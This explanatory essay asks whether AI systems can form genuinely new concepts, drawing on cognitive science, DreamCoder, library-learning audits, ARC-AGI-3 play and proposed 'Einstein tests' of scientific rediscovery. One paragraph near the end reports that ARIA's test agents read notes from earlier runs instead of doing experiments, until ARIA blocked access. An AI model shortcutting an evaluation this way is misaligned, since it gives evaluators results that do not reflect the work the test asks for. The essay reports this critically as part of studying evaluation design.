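Whether an AI system can form new concepts depends partly on where one draws the line between a new concept and a combination of old ones. Negative numbers seem to be a new concept, while "striped umbrella" only combines two old ones. Yet a mathematician can build negative numbers out of counting numbers, roughly by treating −2 as the pair (3, 5), so in one sense they are a combination too. People were arguing about this distinction long before language models existed.

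### Three kinds of creativity

In a widely used account from *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She describes three ways of arriving at one. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within a conceptual space, her term for an established way of thinking with its own rules, such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. Transformational creativity changes those rules so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before.

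Boden compares a conceptual space to a road map. Exploration is like turning off the motorway and perhaps finding a village that was already on the map, whereas transformation is more like re-routing the motorway. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) cites AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games against Lee Sedol as an example of exploration. The move astonished experts, but it was legal and left the rules of Go unchanged. The paper's examples of transformation include non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians created by dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

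Whether someone is exploring a space or transforming it depends on how one defines the space. Negative numbers change the rules of counting, but they fit the rules of a mathematics that already allows pairs of numbers. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A girl who compares sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth* is being creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

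### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onward that learning can't produce a basic concept. He restated the argument at a symposium, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). Learning a concept, he said, means forming a hypothesis and testing it. Suppose a child is learning "green" and guesses that the word applies to everything green. To make that guess, the child must already be able to think of things as green. Testing it can therefore only teach the child the word for a concept they already have.

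The original version allowed that a learner could combine existing concepts into new ones. But Fodor thought that most everyday concepts aren't made of parts, so the conclusion applied to nearly all of them. In the 2005 version he dropped that assumption. Even if "bachelor" means "unmarried man", a person who can form that hypothesis can already think about unmarried men, and according to Fodor, that is all it means to have the concept.

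Fodor allowed that people might acquire some concepts after birth by a process other than learning, much as a newly hatched duckling fixes on the first large moving thing it sees. This makes his conclusion less strange, but it leaves open what the process is. Laurence and Margolis, in *Radical Concept Nativism*, object that earlier replies to Fodor also fail to explain how anyone acquires new basic concepts.

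### How children acquire number

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2014) accepts that most everyday concepts have no definition. She denies both that all learning is hypothesis testing and that a new concept has to be a logical combination of old ones.

One of her examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the point that stays still. When researchers in a planetarium made the sky turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. The nestling learns which way is north without comparing candidates. A list of every pattern it could have stored would describe what the mechanism can do, not hypotheses in the bird's head.

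Whole numbers are a harder case because humans did not evolve a system for representing them. Carey finds that infants can keep track of up to three separate objects and can roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. At about two, children in the United States learn to recite "one, two, three" much as they might recite the alphabet. They then learn what "one" means, and seven to nine months later what "two" means, followed by "three" and "four". During this period a child may count seven toys correctly and still be unable to hand over seven when asked.

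Eventually the child notices that counting a set of three ends on the word that already means three. The child then matches moving one word along the list with adding one object to a set. From then on, the child understands "seven" to mean exactly seven. Carey calls this bootstrapping. The words serve as placeholders, connected to one another before they are connected to quantities, and they get most of their meaning once the child aligns the word list with the sequence of set sizes.

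A parrot named Alex, who could already name sets of one to six objects, did something similar. His trainer taught him to name the written numerals 7 and 8, and later that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7, without showing him seven or eight of anything. The first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he gave his word for seven. This answer did not follow logically from what he knew, which was consistent with "7" meaning any number above six.

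A computer model published in 2012 by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues gives a rival account. It starts with the concepts of exactly one, two, three and four, the order of the counting words, and a general-purpose logic. After evaluating more than 11,000 combinations of these, it learns to count to ten, passing through roughly the same stages as children. It therefore acquires number by combining what it already had. Carey objects that the model is given several concepts that children have to construct. She also admits that nobody knows what logic a two-year-old has, so one can't rule out that children could build the numbers by combination.

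Whether a concept is new or merely a combination of existing ones depends on what the learner starts with. This makes it hard to test whether an AI has formed a new concept. A general-purpose programming language can already express every possible program, so by a strict standard nothing that anyone writes in it is new. That standard doesn't account for how long it would take to find the program.

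### A program that builds its own vocabulary

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, turned concept formation into an algorithm. DreamCoder solves problems by writing short programs, and it enlarges its own programming language as it goes. It repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of practice problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, given only a few examples of inputs and correct outputs.
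2. It looks for fragments that its successful programs have in common, gives the most useful ones names, and adds them to a library. Later programs can use a named fragment as a single operation.
3. It makes up practice problems by assembling random programs from the library, solves them, and trains a neural network to guess which operations a new problem will need.

The shared fragment is not always visible. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from each. Both go through the list, apply an operation to each number and collect the results, but their code may look quite different. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms until the common part appears. This example has about 100 trillion possible rewrites, which DreamCoder stores compactly enough to search in minutes. It finds the fragment that programmers call "map".

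Later concepts build on earlier ones. From problems about lists, DreamCoder first formed an operation for picking out the items that meet a condition. It used that to find the largest number in a list, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the list. The sorting program takes five calls to the library, compared with 32 calls in the original language. DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes using the library, while Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the version in the original language by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

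A simplified calculation shows why the library makes so much difference. With 10 operations to choose from at each step, there are 10³² possible sequences of 32 steps. With 30 operations, there are only about 24 million sequences of five steps. Each new name adds a choice at every step, but a useful one shortens the program, which shrinks the search far more than the extra choice enlarges it.

DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", before it learned a library and 79.6% afterward. In another test, it received arithmetic, a few operations on lists, and numerical data generated from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It learned 93% of the laws and identities. In the process, it formed operations for adding and multiplying vectors, and a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it used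 for both gravity and the force between electric charges.

DreamCoder's physics result is less like Newton's achievement than it sounds, because people had already chosen mass and distance as the quantities to record and had selected problems with shared parts. But DreamCoder did form the intermediate concepts itself. Versions that stored whole solutions, instead of extracting their common parts, solved fewer new problems.

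### When a name pays for itself

DreamCoder names a fragment if doing so reduces the total description length of its library and its solutions. Suppose a fragment is 10 symbols long and occurs n times. Writing it out every time takes 10n symbols. Defining it once and then using a one-symbol name each time takes 10 + n symbols.

| Uses | Written out each time | Named | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
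| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 20 | 200 | 30 | 170 |

Naming the fragment adds one symbol if it occurs once and saves symbols from the second use on. Shorter fragments need more uses. For example, a two-symbol fragment breaks even at two uses and starts to save at three. The table leaves out the information needed to pick a name from the library. Picking one name from 16 takes four bits and picking one from 32 takes five, so a library full of rarely used names makes every program a little longer.

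*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) applies the same rule to concepts in general, treating each concept as a dimension along which experiences can differ. If a system describes objects only by their width, its descriptions of two objects with heights of 4 and 2 leave out those heights. The model measures what is missing as the sum of the squared heights, 16 + 4 = 20. Adding height as a second dimension is worthwhile only if the penalty for an extra dimension is below 20.

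A new dimension therefore has to come from what the existing ones fail to explain, and a small, isolated anomaly is not enough to justify one. Imagining further cases helps only if they add to the unexplained part. These are theorems about a mathematical model, and Amornbunchornvej does not claim that they describe how people think. The drawback of using them as a rule for machines is that the system would reject any concept that does not help with experiences it has already had or imagined.

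Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose two criteria that a new concept should meet. It must repay its cost across a family of tasks, and it must make some tasks solvable that were out of reach within the same search budget. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find within its budget, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same quantity after concept c joins its vocabulary. The criteria are then:

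- Repayment: length of c + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), where the sums cover every task in the family.
- New reach: for some tasks, L(f) is infinite but L′(f) is not.

An abbreviation such as "the Tenant" in a lease is worth defining because it shortens every clause that uses it, but it doesn't let a lawyer express anything new. A trick that solves only one puzzle may extend what a solver can do without being useful enough to justify naming it. DreamCoder's operation for finding the third or fourth largest number appears both to be worth naming and to extend what the system can do, since it shortens solutions and brings sorting within reach.

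As written, though, the repayment formula is a poor test if even one task in the family was unsolvable before the concept was added, because the right-hand side is then infinite. A concept of a million symbols will pass if it lets the system solve that one task, even if no other solution uses it. If one task remains unsolvable afterward, both sides are infinite and the concept fails, however useful it is elsewhere. A simple fix is to compare the length of the solutions found with the concept to their length when every use of its name is replaced by its definition. For sorting, this compares five calls with 32.

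### Concepts whose value appears later

Cao and Yang use the term "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use. They argue that current AI models have plenty of concepts, but that these came from their training data. They put DreamCoder at the third of four levels of autonomy, above programs that only search for better answers in a fixed language. They see no current system at the top level, and DreamCoder falls short of it because people supply its tasks and the way to check its answers.

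The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. A drug trial may take years, but everyone knows in advance what a good result would be. For a new concept, there may be no such standard. A shepherd who only counts sheep has no use for negative numbers, and a test made up of problems about sheep would not show their value, because they are useful for problems that nobody without them would pose.

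Boden described much the same difficulty in 2004, when discussing programs that generate pictures by randomly changing their own rules. She thought that a program could change its rules relatively easily, but that it was hard to state what makes a picture good clearly enough for the program to choose. A person therefore had to pick the best pictures in each generation.

DreamCoder avoids the verifier gap because each of its steps is useful immediately. It named the operation for finding the largest number because that shortened solutions it already had, not because sorting would need it later. It would probably never have named the operation if the people who chose its practice problems had included sorting but nothing easier that used the largest number.

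Human science has the same gap. Cao and Yang suggest that scientists deal with it by having many people follow their curiosity, so that some apparently useless ideas survive until someone needs them. They would like AI systems to keep such ideas too. That would help only if the system could choose among them, because it can generate such ideas much faster than it can find uses for them.

### Libraries without borrowers

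Several groups have tried to get language models to build libraries as DreamCoder does. One system, LEGO-Prover, writes formal mathematical proofs. It stores small proved results, called lemmas, and offers them to the model on later problems. Its developers reported that it solved more problems than a simpler method did, and they credited the growing library.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked whether the system ever used a lemma twice. With GPT-4o mini, the system produced 189 successful proofs and had 583 different lemmas available in its prompts. No lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. One lemma's name appeared in two proofs, but in one of them the name was in a faulty step that other software replaced. Lemmas sometimes helped with a single problem, so the model could use them, but they were too specific to help with another.

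The higher scores came from extra computation. With GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of one set of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler method 23.1%. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, had already found the same lack of reuse in LEGO-Prover and in another system, TroVE. TroVE's gains seemed to come mainly from correcting its own mistakes and comparing several answers.

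These models are about two years behind the best of late 2026, which may build much better libraries, but the method of checking is still useful. To show that a system has formed reusable concepts, researchers have to count how often it uses each one on a different problem and compare the system with one that has no library but uses the same computing power. A growing library and a rising score are not enough evidence on their own.

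### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand and tools

The shorthand that GPT-6 Astra made up while playing ARC-AGI-3 is a good case to check. In one game, s5i5, the player lengthens and shortens colored mechanisms. ARC Prize quotes a plan from Astra's notes that reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colors. Astra also noted which point on the screen to click for each operation. In a different game, it noted the turn and the player's position, direction and what they were carrying.

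In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. It made new tools for each game, including ones that read the screen and searched for good moves. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with maze_solver.py, then added a program for combat when it met the guards and another for moving patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

Within a game, the notation very likely saves more symbols than it takes to define, because Astra has to describe the same few mechanisms again and again. It is less clear whether the notation let Astra solve any level it could not have solved otherwise. One way to test this would be to run Astra with the same memory but require it to keep its notes in ordinary English.

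Results from earlier models suggest caution. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software in which Astra built its tools. The software keeps a complete record of the game so far that the model can search by writing code. This record raised earlier models' scores on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points. Adding note-writing tools and a lasting workspace helped little more. Those models, at least, benefited more from being able to look up exactly what had happened than from the notes they wrote about it.

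In the reported set-up for PRO-LONG, each game begins with a new session and an empty workspace, so nothing carries over between games. The notes in ARC Prize's standard harness also last for only one game. Astra therefore had no opportunity to reuse its notation or tools in a second game, and the ARC-AGI-3 results can't show whether the notation or tools would have provided the benefit across tasks that Cao and Yang require.

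Fox and colleagues tested memory across attempts in NetHack, a dungeon game that ends when the player's character dies. Each agent played the same dungeon five times in a row. Agents that kept a record of earlier attempts scored up to 2.2 times as high as an agent without one. But they carried over a history of events within one game, which is different from forming a concept in one game and using it in another.

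A direct test would let Astra keep its files through 20 games, then have it play new games alongside a copy with an empty folder and the same computing budget. Some of the new games would need to share a mechanism with the old ones for the saved tools to be useful. If the experienced copy won in fewer moves, and the testers could trace the difference to particular tools, Astra would have formed something reusable.

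Even then, most of the known examples are familiar ideas. Programmers have written maze solvers for decades, and coordinates are older. In Boden's terms, Astra showed combinational and exploratory creativity. The games also lack a verifier gap, since a prediction about the next screen can be checked as soon as the screen appears.

### Models that had never seen zero

Removing a concept from a model's training data is the surest way to know that the model did not take it from there. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this with zero in *Nothing from Something*. They trained models on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None had zero among the numbers or as the answer. The models saw the symbol 0 only at the end of answers such as 10. The test consisted of problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

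The main models had 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers trained some models only on arithmetic, and others first on a large collection of web text from which they had removed arithmetic and mathematical symbols. The filter turned most numerals into words, so this text could still contain words such as "nothing" and "zero". The researchers wanted to know whether language would help the models, as Carey thinks counting words help children.

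No model could do it. Accuracy on ordinary problems rose during training, but performance on problems with zero did not improve, with or without language.

Zeng and colleagues then added problems with zero to the training set. With 64 of them, the model that had read text got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer of these problems to reach the same accuracy as an equally large model without language. Language therefore made zero easier to learn from examples, but it did not enable the models to come up with zero themselves, because the examples had already shown them how it works.

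The failure is weaker evidence against invention than it seems. A person who had never seen 0 standing alone might work out that 3 − 3 leaves nothing and still not know what "2 + 6 + 0" meant. The researchers also tested Llama 3.2 and Pythia, two models with about a billion parameters whose training text included ordinary mathematics. These models also failed when new symbols replaced the familiar digits and signs. Their training text must have included a great deal about zero, so a model can evidently fail this test without lacking the concept.

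Results for the other digits raise a similar doubt. When the researchers left out each digit in turn, the models did best with digits in the middle of the range and worst with zero and nine. In arithmetic that used only the digits zero to seven, the hardest were zero and seven. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models were interpolating between neighboring digits, which works less well at the ends of the range. If so, part of the difficulty with zero comes from its position at the end of the range, as it does for nine, and not from its depth as an idea.

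Unlike the leading models of 2026, these models could not reason at length before answering, so the result is poor evidence about Astra.

### Whether language models can change the rules

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that agents built on language models can combine ideas and explore a conceptual space but cannot approach transformational creativity. A language model continues a text in ways its training makes likely, so they expect it to stay within the conceptual space that people have already mapped. They think an agent that writes its own tools will still only fill gaps in that space, because the same model writes the tools.

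They also distinguish between kinds of reasoning. A model can deduce new theorems from established premises and generalize from many cases, but they think it lacks creative abduction. Abduction means inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation, and it is creative when the hypothesis has to be invented. GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler cases, which they count as generalizing.

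The blogger Andy Masley thinks it is obvious that AI can produce new knowledge. For example, Claude worked out for him that renovating Washington's Union Station would cost about as much as half a billion servings of avocado toast, which probably nobody had known before. But he doubts that a model could invent negative numbers if nothing in its training had hinted at them. A reader replied that people may not do this either, since negative numbers developed bit by bit over a long time.

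The argument from likely continuations has a gap, because a chain of likely steps could end in an unlikely idea. Each step of a long multiplication, for example, may be predictable and still lead to a number that nobody has ever written down. Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from human patterns. Developers now train the leading models extensively by rewarding correct results, whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way, so the exception may cover the systems in dispute.

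Leaving the existing space is not difficult in itself either. A language model will leave every known style of thought if someone makes its output random enough, but it will produce nonsense. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, holds that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, and the picture-making programs she had described earlier changed their own rules. Those programs do not refute Franceschelli and Musolesi, because they were not language models and people chose the results, but they suggest that the obstacle is judging new concepts rather than producing them.

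The claim that language models can never transform a conceptual space therefore rests on an argument about how they work. The evidence is thinner and supports a weaker claim. Small models did not come up with the concept of zero, and older models did not reuse their own lemmas. Cao and Yang also cite analyses in which research ideas from language models mostly recombined existing ones. These findings concern particular systems, and stronger ones might do better. On the other side, DreamCoder shows that a machine can form useful concepts within a domain that people have set up, but it is a different kind of program from a language model. The mathematical results of 2026 are also relevant, to the extent that they needed new concepts as well as new proofs.

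*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes transformational creativity as understudied and says that attempts to test it began only recently. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that a general test is possible. One existing method trains a model on examples confined to, say, a flat surface, and then asks it about points above that surface, so that the model has to add a dimension. To design such a task for a real field, the tester would first have to find the missing dimension, which is itself a transformational achievement.

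Boden distinguishes between what is new in history and what is new to its creator. By the second standard, a tester can use a concept that people already have, as long as the system has never encountered it. Ensuring this can require discarding much of the training data. Zeng and colleagues had to remove more than half of the documents to keep arithmetic out of theirs.

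## Testing whether AI can rediscover scientific ideas it has never seen

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake left one concept, zero, out of the training data of some small models. An Einstein test would leave out everything scientists learned after a chosen date and check whether an AI system could make one of those discoveries itself.

Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him asking earlier whether a system could invent Go, not just play it well, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

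General relativity explains gravity as the curving of space and time by matter, and a falling object follows the straightest path through them. Hassabis did not specify how much of this theory a system would have to find, or who would decide.

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a fuller protocol, which covers any great discovery:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough from history.
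2. The committee assembles what people knew before the breakthrough and removes everything later. The system may learn only from this material.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists of the time faced, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they give it the result. If the experiment was not possible, the system can design another.

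The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. To pass, it must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. The five researchers left open how much time and computing power to allow and how many discoveries a system should have to make.

### What counts as a rediscovery

Formal equivalence is a poor standard for judging whether an AI has rediscovered special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists had assumed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, just enough to hide that motion. The Earth's diameter would shrink by about six centimeters.

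By 1904 Lorentz had essentially the equations that Einstein published a year later for converting one observer's measurements into another's, but Einstein interpreted them differently. Zahavy (2026) explains in *LLMs can't jump* that earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré treated the moving observer's time as a fiction, while Einstein took it to be time itself. An AI system that produced only Lorentz's equations could pass a test of the mathematics without the reframing that made Einstein's theory new. Graders would have to read the system's explanation and check, for instance, whether it still relies on an ether.

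The protocol also ends the test if a system gives a wrong answer and insists that it is right. Einstein would have failed in 1913, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a theory of gravity with the wrong equations. Einstein believed that only details remained. They had already found nearly the right equations but rejected them because they mistakenly thought those equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. A fairer test would let a system keep correcting itself as long as it learned only what experiments of the period could have shown.

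Hassabis's cutoff has a different problem, which is that a complete library of knowledge up to 1911 would already include the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Einstein had this idea, which he called his happiest thought, in 1907, and he published it that year and again in 1911. The system would still have to find the link to curvature and the final equations, but the library would have to end in 1906 to test whether it could have the first idea as well.

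### Models trained on old text

Several groups have built time-locked models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis, with 3.3 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of text from before 1900. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla hoped the model would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it phenomena observable at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein toward general relativity.

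The model came closest on the photoelectric effect, when it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit of energy for single particles. A packet of red light carries about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons, however bright it is. Blue light can free them because each packet carries about 2.8.

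The model proposed separate pulses, which are one part of Einstein's idea, but it missed the part that explains why color matters. A grader could reasonably call this a near miss or a failure. On most prompts, the model clearly failed. According to 张, it wrote plausible physics by imitating the phrasing of old texts, without grasping how the phenomena were related.

Hla's cutoff made the task harder than Einstein's. Max Planck introduced packets of energy in December 1900, and Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light does not give the freed electrons more energy. Einstein knew of both results. He also had special relativity to build on when he turned to gravity, whereas a model with a pre-1900 cutoff would have to invent it first. But the elevator prompt gave the model an idea that Einstein had to find for himself.

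A larger time-locked model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) chose that date because American copyright had expired on everything older. The cutoff is too late for testing whether the model can rediscover relativity, but testers could try later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation.

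So far Levine and colleagues have tested whether models trained on such text can learn to program from a few examples, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. The models solved only very simple problems. In the best example, talkie was given a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the function that moves it back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But changing one character is weak evidence, especially since the test allowed 100 attempts at each problem.

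### How later knowledge gets in

talkie knows some things it shouldn't. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The larger version knows about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text with a program that looks for anachronisms, but some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.

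A single footnote in the training data saying that matter curves space could ruin a test of whether a model can discover relativity, while a leaked fact about Roosevelt would not help the model. Filtering by vocabulary would not reliably catch the footnote, because physicists wrote about curved space and a "principle of relativity" before Einstein did.

Modern knowledge can also leak into a time-locked model when it is trained to be a chatbot. Levine and colleagues took their first practice conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had one Claude model grade talkie's answers and another hold conversations with it. This training made the smaller version of talkie write in numbered lists, like a modern website. If a modern model can pass on its style, it might also pass on some of its assumptions about physics.

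### Why a failure shows so little

A time-locked model may fail because it is a weak model. Machine transcriptions of scanned books are full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

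There is also not enough old text. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A collection ending in 1911 would be smaller. Nobody would expect the original ChatGPT to discover general relativity, so we would learn little about AI in general if an equally capable model trained on text up to 1911 failed to do so.

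A small model's failure to rediscover an idea is only weak evidence that language models can't make such discoveries. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they can, and that even if they can, a model this small would succeed only 1% of the time. After a failure, that probability falls to 49.7%. If the test instead used a more capable model, which would succeed 80% of the time if language models can make such discoveries, a failure would lower the probability to 17%.

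Testers could make failures more informative by adding easier tests. They could first check whether the model can solve problems from a physics textbook of its own period, then give it Einstein's principles and ask what follows from them. If a model passed both tests but never proposed a principle of its own, that would be much better evidence of a missing ability than if it couldn't solve the textbook problems.

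Another approach is to disguise the question and give it to a modern model. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology and asks models to solve them. This allows tests of much stronger models, but a model that has read about the discovery may recognize the puzzle and recall the answer, as it might with a disguised version of the chessboard problem.

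### Worlds with invented laws

Testers can avoid old text by inventing laws that nobody has written about. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, describes such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and kept the details secret to keep them out of training data.

ARIA's system, Albert, uses a language model in several roles. An "explorer" makes the first observations with the three to six instruments in each world. A "theorist" then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "director" picks one, and a "technician" carries it out. The last three steps repeat until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

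| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The last three worlds had some rules that no model could work out. But scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models have since replaced the two shown in the table.

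The scoring was lenient. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model has a 40% chance of finding each of five rules in a run, it will find two on average, but its best run out of three will average 2.9. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and 20 false ones would get full marks. The Gemini and GPT models that did the grading agreed with each other, and people checked many of the results, but agreement between graders doesn't make up for the missing penalty.

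A better score would reward correct predictions about experiments the system had not run, since false rules would lead to false predictions. Testers can also make their procedures easier to check. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), for example, registered its plan in advance and released its prompts, the models' answers, two judges' verdicts and the records of human checks.

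ARIA also found that its agents looked for notes from earlier runs and read them instead of doing experiments. A working scientist would be right to do the same, but in this test it made the runs no longer independent, so ARIA blocked access to the old notes.

Finding a hidden rule shows that a system can experiment and reason about unfamiliar facts. But the system may not need a new concept to find the rule, which could combine quantities that the instruments already measure. To test concept formation, the designers would have to keep the instruments from measuring a quantity that makes the rules simple.

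For example, suppose a world contains 100 carts that bounce off one another, and the instruments record only speeds. A system could list how each of the 4,950 pairs behaves, or it could give each cart a single number, which we would call its mass, and predict every collision from those 100 numbers. The tester could then add a new cart, show one collision between it and an old cart, and ask how it will bounce off the other 99. A system with only the list of pairs could not answer, but one that had formed the concept of mass could. That would satisfy both of Cao and Yang's criteria, repayment and new reach.

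### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues, including the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, ran a test of this kind with real physics. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model learned to predict planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

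Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to the product of two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The same law explains tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned something like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law, so they trained it further on some examples of the forces and had it predict the rest.

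The predictions were poor. Separate software searched for a formula that described them and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None of the five made physical sense. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. As a check, the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the software recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions.

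Missing information may explain part of the failure. A planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun, so the model could learn little about mass from the positions. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the positions reveal.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the trouble to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their model. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, but the symbols did not show that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The model never learned an accurate map of space, so it could not work out distances. Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

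With those changes the model learned Kepler's ellipses. It learned something like Newton's force only when the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions. The reason lies in how motion works over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it without computing the acceleration. A model given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

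So the original failure did not come from a fixed limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues knew the answer, and the restriction that made the difference reflects the fact that, under Newton's laws, the next moment depends only on the present state. In Roitblat's terms, people still supplied part of the representation. Liu and colleagues showed that a general kind of network can represent the law, but not whether an AI system would choose the helpful restriction itself.

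### Whether general relativity needed more than compression

Like Franceschelli and Musolesi, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy thinks language models lack creative abduction. He argues that discovering general relativity required it. The philosopher Charles Peirce illustrated the types of inference with beans. If all the beans in a bag are white, we can deduce that a bean from it will be white. If we draw many beans and all are white, we can infer by induction that the whole bag is. If we find white beans on the table, we can guess by abduction that they came from the bag.

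Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are close to mastering deduction. He expects that a model could derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* notes that he also thinks they can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. He denies only that they can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words.

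He mainly argues against the view that scientific discovery is a kind of data compression, in which a scientist looks for the shortest description of the observations. In 1907, a system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally, and Newton's theory fitted nearly every measurement. Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the theory's predictions, but astronomers had tried to explain this with an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan.

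A defender of compression could reply that Einstein shortened the theory itself by unifying gravity and inertia. Zahavy answers that Einstein went through more complicated theories before reaching a simpler one, and that a system looking for short descriptions might have added Vulcan instead.

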